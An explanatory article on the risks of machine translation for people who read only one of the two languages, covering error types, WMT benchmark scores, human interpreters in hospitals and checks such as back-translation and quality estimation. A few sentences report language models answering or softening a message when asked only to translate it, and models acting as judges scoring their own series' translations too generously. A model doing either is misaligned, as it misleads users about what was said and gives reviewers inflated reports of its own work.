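# Machine translation that its users cannot check

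## What a person who reads only one language can see of a translation

Machine translation is translation by software, including dedicated tools such as Google Translate and general-purpose language models (the software behind chatbots). Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time people used it to get the gist of a foreign text. People now use it to translate hospital instructions, asylum statements, court papers and emergency warnings, and to moderate online posts, often with nobody present who reads both languages. The source is the text being translated. A monolingual user is someone who relies on a translation and can read only one of its two languages, even if they speak others.

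Suppose a tenant in Berlin reads English and no German. A letter arrives from the housing office, she photographs it with her phone, and a translation app gives her this:

> You only need to answer this letter if your circumstances have changed.

A woman who cannot read German reads a machine translation of a letter from the office that pays her housing benefit. Her circumstances have not changed, so she puts the letter in a drawer. The German sentence was "Sie müssen dieses Schreiben auch dann beantworten, wenn sich Ihre Verhältnisse nicht geändert haben", which means that she must answer even if her circumstances have not changed. Some weeks later the office stops her benefit.

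The English sentence is correctly spelled and grammatical, its tone suits an office, and offices do send letters with that instruction. She can compare the date and the reference number, because digits look the same in both texts. But the app mishandled two small words, "auch dann" ("even then"), and she cannot tell that they matter more than the others.

### Who loses, and who would hear of it

The tenant's case is inbound translation, in which the user wants to read a text in a language she doesn't know. She bears the loss herself. The office does not know that she used an app, so it sees only that she failed to reply. If it writes again, she translates the second letter on the same phone. She learns of the error if she happens to show the letter to someone who reads German.

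In outbound translation, the user writes in their own language and cannot read the text that the software produces for someone else. For example, a landlord might send a translated notice to a Polish-speaking family. He knows what he meant, so the translation feels safer to him than it is, but the family bears most of the harm from an error. They did not choose the software and may not know that he used any. They can ask what he meant if the Polish is garbled, but if it is fluent and wrong, they act on it, and he assumes they understood because they did not ask.

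The third kind of reader is a judge, police officer or social media moderator who relies on a translation to make a decision about another person. A mistranslation then harms the person who wrote or spoke the original. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation system turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. He could have corrected the translation in seconds. But an official or moderator who already suspects the writer has little reason to ask him what he wrote, and only someone who sees the translation can object to it. If nobody shows it to him, the case closes without the error being noticed.

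A nurse and a patient passing a phone back and forth each occupy two of these positions, reading inbound and sending outbound by turns.

### Adequacy, fluency and critical errors

Translation researchers distinguish adequacy, which is how fully a translation keeps the meaning of the source, from fluency, which is how natural and grammatical it reads, whatever its accuracy. The tenant's sentence is entirely fluent but hardly adequate. Judging adequacy requires reading both texts, so someone who can read only the translation can judge its fluency but not its adequacy. A sender who cannot read the translation can judge neither.

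Published scores often combine fluency with adequacy, which is how well a translation keeps the source's meaning. In *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, a language model grades the two separately and the developers average the grades. A perfectly fluent sentence with none of the source's meaning would get half marks.

Many translation errors only irritate the reader briefly. A critical error is a mistranslation that could change what the reader does or what someone decides about a person. The way the software generates text helps explain why critical errors so often appear in well-written prose.

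A neural system produces its translation piece by piece, each piece being a word or part of one. At every step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the source and the pieces already written, and it usually takes one of the most probable. For a source x and a translation made of pieces y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

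A translation system predicts each word from the source and the translation so far. Developers train these systems, especially language models, on far more ordinary text in single languages than on texts paired with their translations, so the systems become very good at continuing a sentence the way people do. They rely more on that skill where the source is ambiguous, noisy or in a language with little training data. An early mistake also affects every later prediction, so the rest of the sentence tends to fit the mistake.

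A translation system can easily lose a negation, because "not" is one piece among perhaps twenty, and the rest remain nearly as probable and just as grammatical without it. A word with two opposite uses can also reverse the meaning. Deng and colleagues cite a test of Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions, in which the English advice to "hold" (stop taking) a kidney medicine until the patient had spoken to a doctor was translated into Chinese as advice to keep taking it. Most of the translations in that test were acceptable.

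The phrase-based systems that Google Translate used until it began moving to neural models in 2016 tracked which source words they had covered and did not finish until they had covered them all. A standard neural system does not track this. It stops when an ending is probable, so a paragraph can be missing a clause and still end naturally. The older systems often wrote broken sentences, which were a sign to the reader that something was wrong.

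Translation systems get pronouns wrong when the source language leaves out information that the target language needs. Turkish has one word, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". English requires a choice, and the system picks the likelier pronoun in context, so a nurse tends to become "she". A wrong choice is a minor flaw in a novel, but it can change who hit whom in a witness statement. Spanish and Japanese speakers often leave out the subject, and the system has to supply one.

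Numbers are prone to error because a wrong number can read as fluently as the right one. For example, 15 and 50 fit equally well in almost any sentence. Chinese also counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so converting them into English takes a small calculation in which a zero can be lost. Translation systems invent content mostly when the source gives them little to work with, such as a scrap of text or a bad transcript of speech. A language model can also answer a message instead of translating it, soften an insult, or add an explanation that the writer never gave.

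The output can even be in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate the same documents and used scoring software to pick the best version of each. For 54 of the 198 English documents meant to be translated into Kazakh, the software picked a version in another language, which was Russian in 51 cases. A sender who reads neither Kazakh nor Russian could have sent these without noticing the error.

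### How good the best systems are

The main public test is an annual campaign run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, which evaluated 60 systems, with human judges for 16 language pairs. For 14 of these pairs, professional translators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage, typically about a hundred words, from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat a professional translation the organisers had commissioned. The table covers the pairs scored from 0 to 100 that included a human translation.

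| Pair (2025) | Best machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
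| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The scores are comparable mainly within a row, because each language pair had its own judges. The Maasai row is hard to interpret because the judges gave the human translation under 10 as well. The human translations are also an imperfect benchmark. Kocmi and colleagues point out that professionals made them without the checking that a sworn translation gets. They also chose kinds of text that people without specialist knowledge could judge, chiefly news, fiction, social media posts and speech, so the scores don't measure how well a consent form or an asylum interview is translated.

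For big European languages and Chinese, the best system's translations in 2025 were about as good as ordinary commissioned ones, and often better. For Estonian and Icelandic, which have a million speakers or fewer, its translations scored lower than the human translator's, by ten points for Icelandic.

A user seldom knows whether they have the best system. One WMT entry, an unnamed online translation service labelled ONLINE-B, scored 90.6 for Serbian, 51.8 for Icelandic and 1.7 for Egyptian Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner but scored 60.6 for Egyptian Arabic, below the 77.0 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

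The 2026 results are less complete. WMT (2026) planned to have human judges evaluate every submitted system. Kanojia and colleagues recomputed results from the released scores for 16 language pairs. In their ranking, human translation from scratch came first, although such translations exist for only six of those pairs. Machine output corrected by humans ranked eighth or second, depending on the averaging method. Across the whole release, the judges marked 561,481 errors and graded 49.1% of them major. Even the human translations from scratch had about three major errors per ten passages.

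Kanojia and colleagues also report, for each language pair, the gap between their own system's score and the average of six leading systems. Adding that gap to their score gives the six an average of roughly 80 to 85 for Estonian, Kazakh, Russian, Armenian, Icelandic and Ukrainian, about 88 for Japanese and about 76 for Belarusian. These rough figures suggest that the leading systems have moved close together for mid-sized languages. Speech and images remain harder to translate than text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots, and speech was also the most difficult material in 2025. Much of the communication between patients and nurses, or drivers and police officers, is spoken.

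For newer models, most of the evidence is automatic scores. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports the grades two language models gave to translations of a public test set from 2022, which may be in later models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 95.2 between English and the better-covered languages and 93.8 between English and 64 languages with less training text. Microsoft Translator scored 89.1 and 79.4 on the same two groups. These scores suggest that translation quality drops only slightly for less-covered languages with a strong model, but much more with an ordinary translation service.

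The team's figures on everyday material are less encouraging. It examined 5,000 real-world outputs of its own previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of them, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. It claims that the new model cuts the share with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would leave about 32% and between 5 and 6%. Many of these errors will be harmless, and a developer's own count deserves some suspicion, though a developer has little reason to overstate the faults of its old model. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) carried the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". By 2025 the WMT campaign was looking for harder texts, because the old ones no longer separated good systems from better ones.

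### Why using it does not teach when to trust it

People learn to judge most tools by using them, because they notice when a knife is blunt or a map is wrong, but they usually don't notice when a translation is wrong. The tenant has used her app two hundred times, and nearly every time she learned nothing about whether the translation was right.

Suppose one translation in twenty contains an error that matters, and the user hears about one such error in ten. After two hundred translations there have been ten errors and she knows of one, so she observes an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 5%. In general, the rate she observes is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that come to light, and she has no way to estimate that share.

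The errors that users notice are also a skewed sample. They notice absurd dishes on menus and sentences that stop making sense halfway through, and learn that bad translations look bad. That lesson would mislead them about the housing letter. Deng and colleagues cite research suggesting that fluent but inadequate translations do not lower people's trust. They also point out that as systems improve, trust rises, while the remaining errors become rarer and harder to spot but no less serious.

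Lessons a user learns about a system in one language may not hold in another. Someone who has had good results with Serbian on ONLINE-B still doesn't know how well it translates Egyptian Arabic, and the screen looks the same for both. Deng and colleagues warn that people may not know of such differences and so may not adjust when they switch languages. Vendors also replace the model behind an app from time to time, which can make even sound experience out of date.

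Some people can check a translation because they know a little of the other language. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States, including a surgeon in obstetrics and gynaecology who used Google Translate to find the right word in Spanish, but not in other languages, because only in Spanish could she tell whether the result was correct. By contrast, a family doctor in the same study used it on early ward rounds after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter, mostly for rarer languages, where a doctor has the least experience to go on and the software is more likely to be wrong.

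## Choosing who translates: relatives, children, staff, professionals or a machine

The doctor who gave up after 15 minutes on hold had other options: a longer wait, a colleague or relative who spoke the patient's language, or an examination with hardly any talking. Anyone who needs a translation first makes a choice like this, which largely determines who could notice a mistake later. Most of the research comes from American hospitals and concerns interpreting, the translation of speech.

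### What software usually replaces

Often no professional interpreter would have been used, though people tend to compare translation software with one. *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* (Flores, 2006) cites a study of emergency departments in which staff used no interpreter for 46% of patients with limited English. When someone does interpret, it is commonly an ad hoc interpreter, an untrained person who is at hand. Flores lists relatives, friends, support staff and strangers from the waiting room or the street.

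Until 1999, emergency doctors at Good Samaritan, a hospital in Phoenix, often fetched a janitor to translate or hoped that the patient had brought a bilingual relative, according to Phoenix New Times' *Critical Connection*. The hospital then hired trained interpreters, who helped 33,500 people in the programme's first year, or about 90 a day. That gives some idea of how many conversations had previously gone through janitors and relatives, or had not happened.

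A May 2026 report on language access by the US Commission on Civil Rights found that hospitals still rely on relatives, children and untrained bilingual staff, and on machine translation without clear quality controls, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Money is part of the reason. Medicare and most state Medicaid programmes, the main public health insurers in the United States, do not pay for interpreters, according to The Nation's Health. Flores considered the cost modest, citing a 2002 government estimate of an extra $4.04 per doctor's visit.

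Sometimes nobody interprets at all. The ACLU of New Mexico's *Why Language Assistance is Vital to the Health of Indigenous People* describes Larry Williams, a Navajo speaker whose wife usually translated for him. She had to leave the emergency room for her own dialysis, and the two daughters who stayed were not fluent in Navajo. Staff treated him for a urinary infection and sent him home. He came back that evening in septic shock and died two days later. This account comes from the ACLU, which is backing the family's lawsuit. The lawsuit argues that staff missed his confusion because they could not talk to him properly.

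For a doctor with no interpreter, an app is usually better than no translation if it handles the patient's language at all. But if every nurse has an app, a hospital manager may feel less pressure to pay for telephone interpreters, and the software then replaces professionals too.

### What recorded visits show

*Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) analysed audio recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families with limited English to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts, collected during a 30-month period. Of these visits, 20 had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc interpreter and 10 had none. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have affected the child's care. In Physician's Weekly, Flores gave the example of an interpreter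 who confuses tablespoons with teaspoons, which triples a dose.

Among professional interpreters' errors, 12% had possible clinical consequences, compared with 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. Untrained interpreters did no better than no interpreter on this measure, but a share of errors doesn't reflect how much each family managed to say, which may have been less without an interpreter.

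Training made a larger difference than professional status. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors had possible consequences. Professionals with less training made a median of 33, and 12% of their errors had possible consequences. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one possibly consequential error every four visits for the well-trained interpreters and four per visit for the others. Years of experience made no significant difference, perhaps because interpreters, like app users, seldom hear about their mistakes.

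The study is small, covers one language and did not test software. Staff did not assign interpreters at random, so the visits may have differed in other ways. Flores campaigned for paid interpreters, but his work is not the only evidence for the result. The Nation's Health describes a 2015 study of Spanish-speaking patients at a public hospital clinic, in which trained interpreters halved the error rate.

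An earlier study by Flores's group, published in 2003, includes a mistake that resembles a fluent machine error. A nurse practitioner prescribed the oral antibiotic amoxicillin for a seven-year-old girl's ear infection, and the interpreter told the mother to put it in the girl's ears. Because the infection was in her ears, the mother had little reason to question the instruction.

### The word "intoxicado"

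Writers on medical interpreting often cite Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old who developed a severe headache on 22 January 1980 and arrived at a South Florida hospital in a coma. Doctors treated him for a drug overdose while he bled inside his skull. Accounts differ on how long they took to find the bleeding, from a day and a half to nearly three days. He became quadriplegic, and the case ended in a $71 million settlement.

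In the usual version, one mistranslated word caused all this. "Intoxicado" can mean ill from something eaten or drunk, but the hospital took it to mean "intoxicated". Retellings differ on how that happened. The law firm Nelson Hardiman blames an interpreter. Van Kempen (2007), in *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, writes that nobody in the emergency department spoke Spanish. In Flores's account, the girlfriend and her mother repeated the word to paramedics.

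Gail Price-Wise, who wrote a book about the case, found a more complicated story. According to a review of the book by Paradigm Education, the emergency doctor spoke no Spanish and questioned Ramirez's mother through her friend, whose English was poor, and the friend's daughter, who was Ramirez's girlfriend. He had trouble following and settled for the "gist", which he took to be that Ramirez had fought with his girlfriend and that his mother thought he was intoxicated. The mother told Price-Wise that she had spoken to the doctor in English herself. *An intoxicating error* (Working Immigrants, 2016) quotes her as saying that a hamburger had "intoxicated" Ramirez and that there had been no alcohol or drugs.

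The doctor covering intensive care, a fluent Spanish speaker from Bolivia, did not correct the mistake. He may not have known the Cuban meaning of the word. He also told Price-Wise that a brain haemorrhage is not the first thing a doctor thinks of on seeing a young, comatose Hispanic man. *Intoxicado* (Zhang, 2017) quotes a passage by Price-Wise saying that the physical examination had also pointed to an overdose at first.

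So the word mattered less than the usual version of the story suggests. The diagnosis already fitted what the doctors expected, and nobody asked the mother a simple follow-up question such as "What did he drink?" A present-day app, given her whole sentence in Spanish, would probably have translated it as food poisoning, because the hamburger makes that meaning likely. But the emergency doctor at least knew that he had only the gist, and a fluent mistranslation would have given him no such warning.

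### Relatives and children

A relative may be the only person available who speaks both languages, and often understands what the patient means better than a stranger would. But relatives also have their own feelings and interests. Undark's *Where Interpreters Are Scarce, Immigrant Health Care Is Lost in Translation* describes Marlon Munoz, who interprets for family and friends and had to tell his wife that she had breast cancer. Flores warns that an ad hoc interpreter's priorities may conflict with the patient's, and that people may not mention domestic violence, drug use or sexually transmitted diseases in front of one. If a violent husband interprets for his wife, he controls what she and the doctor hear from each other.

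A child language broker is a child who interprets or translates for adults in the family. Hospitals often don't even record the patient's language, so their records show little about how often children interpret. Flores describes Raul, a 12-year-old with limited English who interpreted for himself at a Boston emergency department. His mother said in Spanish that he had been dizzy and looked pale, but Raul told the doctor that he had been "like paralyzed". AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, reports another visit in which an 11-year-old interpreting for a sibling made 58 errors, 84% of them with potential clinical consequences.

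Children also leave things out. AHRQ notes that children are often embarrassed by questions about menstruation or bowel movements and tend to ignore them, and that parents avoid sensitive subjects in front of their children. A phone app would at least let a mother answer such questions without her son in the room.

If the child who interprets falls ill, the parents lose their interpreter. Van Kempen describes Gricelda, a 13-year-old in the Phoenix area who often translated for her Spanish-speaking parents. When they took her to an emergency room with severe stomach pains, she was too ill to explain her symptoms. Doctors diagnosed gastritis and sent her home. The next day a 14-year-old friend translated at another doctor's office, but that visit did not help either. Gricelda died a few hours after the hospital finally discovered that her appendix had ruptured.

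Some studies link frequent brokering to stress in children, and others link it to better school results and pride in being useful. Leland Yee, a California legislator who had interpreted for his mother as a child, proposed a bill to stop state-funded organisations from using children under 15 as medical interpreters. Such a law would still leave children translating gas bills and letters from school.

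### Comparing the options

Choosing a translator starts with finding out which language the person speaks. Van Kempen describes Rita Quintero, a Tarahumara woman from Mexico whom a Kansas hospital held for 12 years as mentally ill. Staff occasionally called in Spanish interpreters, but she knew little Spanish. The hospital released her after someone found an interpreter who spoke her language. A translation app set to Spanish would have failed in the same way.

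The evidence favours a well-trained professional for accuracy in conversation. Even the best software does worse on speech than on written text. Relatives and staff vary too much to rank, and knowing a little of a language can be dangerous. Flores describes a trainee doctor who misunderstood two words from a Spanish-speaking mother, who had said that her two-year-old "hit herself" falling off a tricycle. The doctor suspected abuse and called social services. With no interpreter present, the social services worker had the mother sign over custody of her two children.

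A professional or a bilingual cousin who is unsure of a word can ask the speaker what they meant, and the cousin may already know that the speaker says "sugar" for diabetes. An ordinary translation app picks a meaning without asking. A language model can ask if its instructions allow it, but the user has to think to set it up that way. Listeners can often tell when a human interpreter is struggling, because the interpreter hesitates or turns a long answer into three words.

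Professional interpreters are bound by confidentiality, unlike relatives. Van Kempen warns that a doctor who uses an informal interpreter may be liable if that person reveals medical information. Someone from a small community, where any interpreter might know the family, may prefer an app because no interpreter hears the conversation, though the app may send it to a company's servers. Other people want a human being there. Michigan Public (2014) reported on a patient and a doctor who both much preferred an interpreter in the room to one on the telephone.

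Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, argue that a person still has to revise machine output, partly because someone must take responsibility for errors. A hospital can retrain or dismiss an interpreter, but it has no such control over a patient's nephew, and a doctor who uses a free translation app is probably the only person who will be held responsible for its mistakes. A 2010 report on 1,373 malpractice claims found 35 in which inadequate interpreting had led to severe harm, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Medical interpreters in short supply as health coverage grows*. The true number of such cases is probably much higher because, as Van Kempen points out, patients whose language makes the health system hard to use often have trouble with the legal system too.

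These options can also be combined. A relative who would interpret a discharge sheet poorly can still compare an app's translation with the original and catch a reversed instruction. Ayvazyan and colleagues describe community workers in Melbourne who took machine-translated health messages and reworded them for their own communities, often as audio or video.

The table sets out a reasonable choice for different stakes and different alternatives.

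| What a mistake could cost | A professional is available | Only a relative, friend or colleague is available | Only software is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little time or embarrassment (directions, the gist of an article) | Use software; a professional is unnecessary | Use either | Use software |
| Money or a deadline (a housing letter, a bill) | Use software for a first reading, then have the professional confirm what to do | Use software and ask the other person to compare both texts | Use software, run the available checks and ask the sender to confirm before acting or ignoring it |
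| Health, liberty or legal rights (consent, medicines, a statement) | Use the professional, with software only to bridge the wait | Use an adult with no stake in the outcome, for urgent matters only, and keep trying to reach a professional | Use software for what cannot wait, in short sentences, and postpone the rest |
| Safety or privacy within the family (abuse, sexual health) | Use a professional whom the person accepts, with relatives out of the room | Do not use relatives; use software in private while looking for a professional | Use software in private, and postpone decisions that can wait |

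## Checks that can be run without knowing the language

Users who have only software to translate for them can still test its output before relying on it. Most of the available checks either let them compare two texts in their own language or have another program read the text for them. A sender who wrote the original can use more of these checks than the tenant with the German letter, who cannot read the text she would need to compare against.

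### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the output back into the original language so that the user can compare it with the original text. Suppose a pharmacist who reads no German writes "You must not stop taking these tablets suddenly" for a German patient. She has an app translate it, pastes the German into a different service to get English again, and looks for changes from her original sentence, especially in numbers and in small words such as "not", "must" and "until".

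Suppose the app makes a mistake common among English speakers learning German and writes "Sie müssen diese Tabletten nicht plötzlich absetzen". "Müssen" looks like "must", but "müssen nicht" means "do not have to", so the German means only that the patient doesn't have to stop taking the tablets suddenly. The second service translates this back into English as "You must not stop taking these tablets suddenly", because the usual warning is a much more likely English sentence than the literal translation. This matches what the pharmacist wrote, so she prints the label.

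Suppose the app correctly translates the sentence as "Sie dürfen diese Tabletten nicht plötzlich absetzen". "Absetzen" is the ordinary verb for coming off a medicine, but it also means to set something down. The second service translates it back as "You must not put these tablets down suddenly". The pharmacist distrusts the correct label, rewords her sentence and may end up with a worse translation.

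Translating a text into another language and back tests two translations at once, and a user who can't read that language can't tell which one failed. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, lists this among the limits of its method. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, cites research in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Back-translation is therefore more useful for choosing an app than for approving a single label.

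Some errors will almost certainly disappear when a text is translated back into English. English has one word for "you", so a rudely informal German text will look polite. If the app has written Russian instead of Kazakh, a service that detects the language automatically will translate the Russian perfectly well, but the sender can check which language it detected.

The tenant could translate her English version back into German and compare it with the letter by eye, but even a good translation seldom comes back in the original wording. Software can make that comparison over many texts. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a test on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The software translated each one back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording survived. The worst-ranked fifth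 contained 67.1% of the major errors, though more than three in four of its translations had none. The researchers had filled the set with risky passages, which makes errors easier to find than in ordinary text.

### Questions answered twice

A question-answer table lists questions about the source, each answered once from the source and once from the back-translated output, so that mismatches show. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, automated the method. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a second program discards any that the sentence doesn't support. Another model then writes three or four questions and answers each one twice, using Google Translate for the return trip. For the faulty tablet label, a faithful back-translation would give this:

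| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from "You do not have to stop taking these tablets suddenly" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the patient taking? | Tablets | Tablets |
| May the patient stop suddenly? | No | Yes, but there is no need to |

The pharmacist no longer has to notice a small change of wording, because the table shows what the change would mean for the patient. But if the back-translation has corrected the error, both columns show "No" and the table misses it. The table also misses anything the questions don't cover, and Ki and colleagues found that it handled changes of degree poorly, such as "small" becoming "very small".

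Ki and colleagues tested the method on BioMQM, a set of biomedical translations from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese in which professional translators had marked the errors. Software accepted or rejected each translation according to its score, and the researchers compared these decisions with the professionals' markings. Decisions based on question-answer scores were correct 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for comparing the back-translation directly with the source and between 59.6% and 63.8% for two established scoring programs. The 75.75% came from comparing answers by their shared words. When the researchers compared answers by overall similarity of meaning instead, accuracy fell to 63.77%.

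The average score is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is translated correctly. Translations with a critical error averaged 0.688, against 0.736 for those with at most a neutral remark. One wrong answer among three or four barely changes the average, so a user should read the individual answers.

### Scores and highlighted words

Quality estimation software scores a translation from the source text and the output, without a correct version to compare. Developers usually train it on translations that people have rated, and it predicts the rating a person would give. The tenant could use it as easily as the pharmacist, since both only need to read a number. But they can't tell from the number what is wrong or whether the error matters to them.

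A translation can also get a high quality score and still fail its purpose. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) gives the example of an Indonesian line of film dialogue that Google Translate translated into Korean. CometKiwi, a widely used scoring program, gave the translation 0.895, among the top quarter of its scores. The translation met only 2 of the 23 requirements on a checklist for that scene, mainly because it was too cold for a moment that called for warmth. The paper also covers translations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, 10% to 12% of those that scoring methods put in their top quarter met no more than 60% of their checklists. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the checklists and marked the translations, so its marks for its own work may be too high.

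Some programs highlight the words they classify as wrong, often with a severity for each. This suits inbound translation, where the user can read the highlighted words. In outbound translation, the pharmacist would see "müssen" highlighted and have to look it up. If the software has left out a clause, there may be nothing to highlight.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' highlights with those of professional linguists on 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 WMT campaigns. The table shows how closely each checker's highlights agreed with a professional's.

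| Checker | Professional's errors found | Professional's serious errors found | Checker's marks that the professional shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| Fluent bilingual without translation training | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| xCOMET, a dedicated error-marking program | 18.3% | 33.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 51.5% | 74.7% | 46.2% |
| Three language models, reports combined | 60.3% | 82.0% | 45.8% |

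Professionals found fewer than half of each other's errors, so these figures measure agreement more than accuracy. By that measure, the best language models now match a professional in English–Russian, while the older program is far behind. The models did worse elsewhere. In English–Italian, the combined report found 78.5% of the serious errors that a human annotator had marked, but only about one in ten of its highlights matched any human mark. For a second human annotator, the share was still only one in five, partly because the annotators in that test marked few errors. A user who sees so many highlights would still struggle to know which to take seriously.

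### Asking a language model for a written assessment

Anyone can paste a source text and its translation into a chatbot and ask whether they mean the same thing, and it helps to ask for details. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) includes a prompt for comparing a back-translation with its original. The prompt requires a score from 0 to 100, one of ten quality categories, and a list of issues with their severity.

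In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested whether models could identify English–German translations that contain critical errors. They measured this with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. On SynCED-EnDe 2025, where researchers had planted the errors and checked them by hand, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.97 when it judged each sentence three times and the majority decided. With the same method, it scored only 0.42 on the 2021 WMT test, whose changes of meaning are subtler. A smaller model trained on about 170,000 labelled examples scored 0.51 on the 2021 test.

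The models in that experiment are old by 2026 standards, and Popov and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones would do better. But the gap between the two test sets matters for anyone reading a vendor's claims, because a model can detect nearly all planted errors and still be mediocre at detecting subtle ones.

### Asking the system how sure it is

A user can also ask the translating model to rate its confidence. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tried five ways of doing this, including asking for a list of doubtful passages, a number for each word, and labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They used two older open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, on WMT24 translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, in which people had already marked the errors.

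The F1 score for error detection combines the share of wrong words found with the share of flagged words that were wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the five languages, the ways of asking scored between 0.10 and 0.17. The models' internal probabilities did about as badly, partly because a model divides its probability between equally correct synonyms.

Calibration is a separate test. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the words given 90% confidence are correct. Verbal confidence labels for whole words were off by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and numerical scores by 24 to 26. The numerical scores were also coarse, all multiples of 0.1. Even good calibration wouldn't necessarily help the pharmacist find the wrong words. A system that gets 95% of words right and reports 95% confidence in every word is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the wrong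 words from the right ones.

Marashian and colleagues asked the model about its translation in a separate prompt, without telling it that the translation was its own. They did not test what happens when a user asks "Are you sure?" in the same chat.

### When the checker shares the translator's mistakes

Developers train translation programs and checkers on much the same material, often the same web pages and collections of translated text. If a mistranslation is common there, both programs may treat it as normal. A checker that has learned what a certain kind of text usually contains may also fill in the usual content where the translation departs from it.

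Oksanen's experiment shows that back-translation can hide errors. He took manuals from one maker of farm machinery in 24 languages and planted 5,332 errors, such as a changed number, a missing "not", or "must" weakened to "should". He then had a small language model translate the altered texts back into English, before and after training it on other manuals from the same maker. The weakened obligations were still visible in 94% of the back-translations before training but in only 30% after it, although the model's score on a standard quality measure rose from 80.0 to 84.9. In one case, the English was "Used oil must be collected and disposed of", the altered Estonian had "should", and the trained model translated it back as "must".

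The trained back-translator had learned that English manuals contain "must", whether or not the text in the other language has an equivalent. The effect was strongest for sentences close to the training text, but even on new text the share of errors that were visible fell to 42%. Ki and colleagues had expected that a good back-translator would be unlikely to hide errors and would at worst raise false alarms. The untrained model's results partly support this, since 81% of all the planted errors were still visible in its back-translations. But a company that tunes its back-translator on its own documents could make the check worse even as the back-translator's quality scores improve.

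A checker with similar training data can still find errors. Oksanen also trained the same small model on the same manuals to read both texts and report differences. It caught 91% of the planted errors, up from 19% before training, but missed every change of a tightening torque's unit from "Nm" (newton metres) to "N". On genuine Finnish translations it raised 20 alerts in 500 passages, and 19 of them were false. A simple program that compared digits and units caught every planted change of number or unit, and a careful person can make the same comparison by eye.

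Language models used as judges also tend to favour translations by related models. *FiRE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 preferred translations by slightly older models from their own series more than human raters did, in English–Chinese and Russian–Chinese. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of translation from classical languages, the translation system's built-in judge scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did, in all 12 conditions. A judge that scored every translation generously would produce the same gap. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for generosity and still finds that models favour their own answers, though it tested medical answers rather than translations. Hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. According to *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), the bias is stronger in languages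 with little digital text, because each model uses a narrow set of phrases in those languages and then recognises them.

A second system used to check translations catches far fewer errors than its accuracy suggests if it shares the translation system's mistakes. Suppose the translation system makes critical errors in 50 of 1,000 sentences, and the checker misses one error in ten. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, 5 errors get through. But if both have learned the same wrong meaning for 20 of the 50, the checker passes all 20 and misses 3 of the other 30, so 23 get through.

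The Pali study provides real numbers for the same calculation. Its 3,000 translations contained about 207 major errors. Back-translation found 139 of them, and a score based mainly on how unusual the Pali passage was found 147. If the two checks had missed errors independently, the score would have caught about 48 of the 68 errors that back-translation missed. It caught 19, because back-translation also found the other 128.

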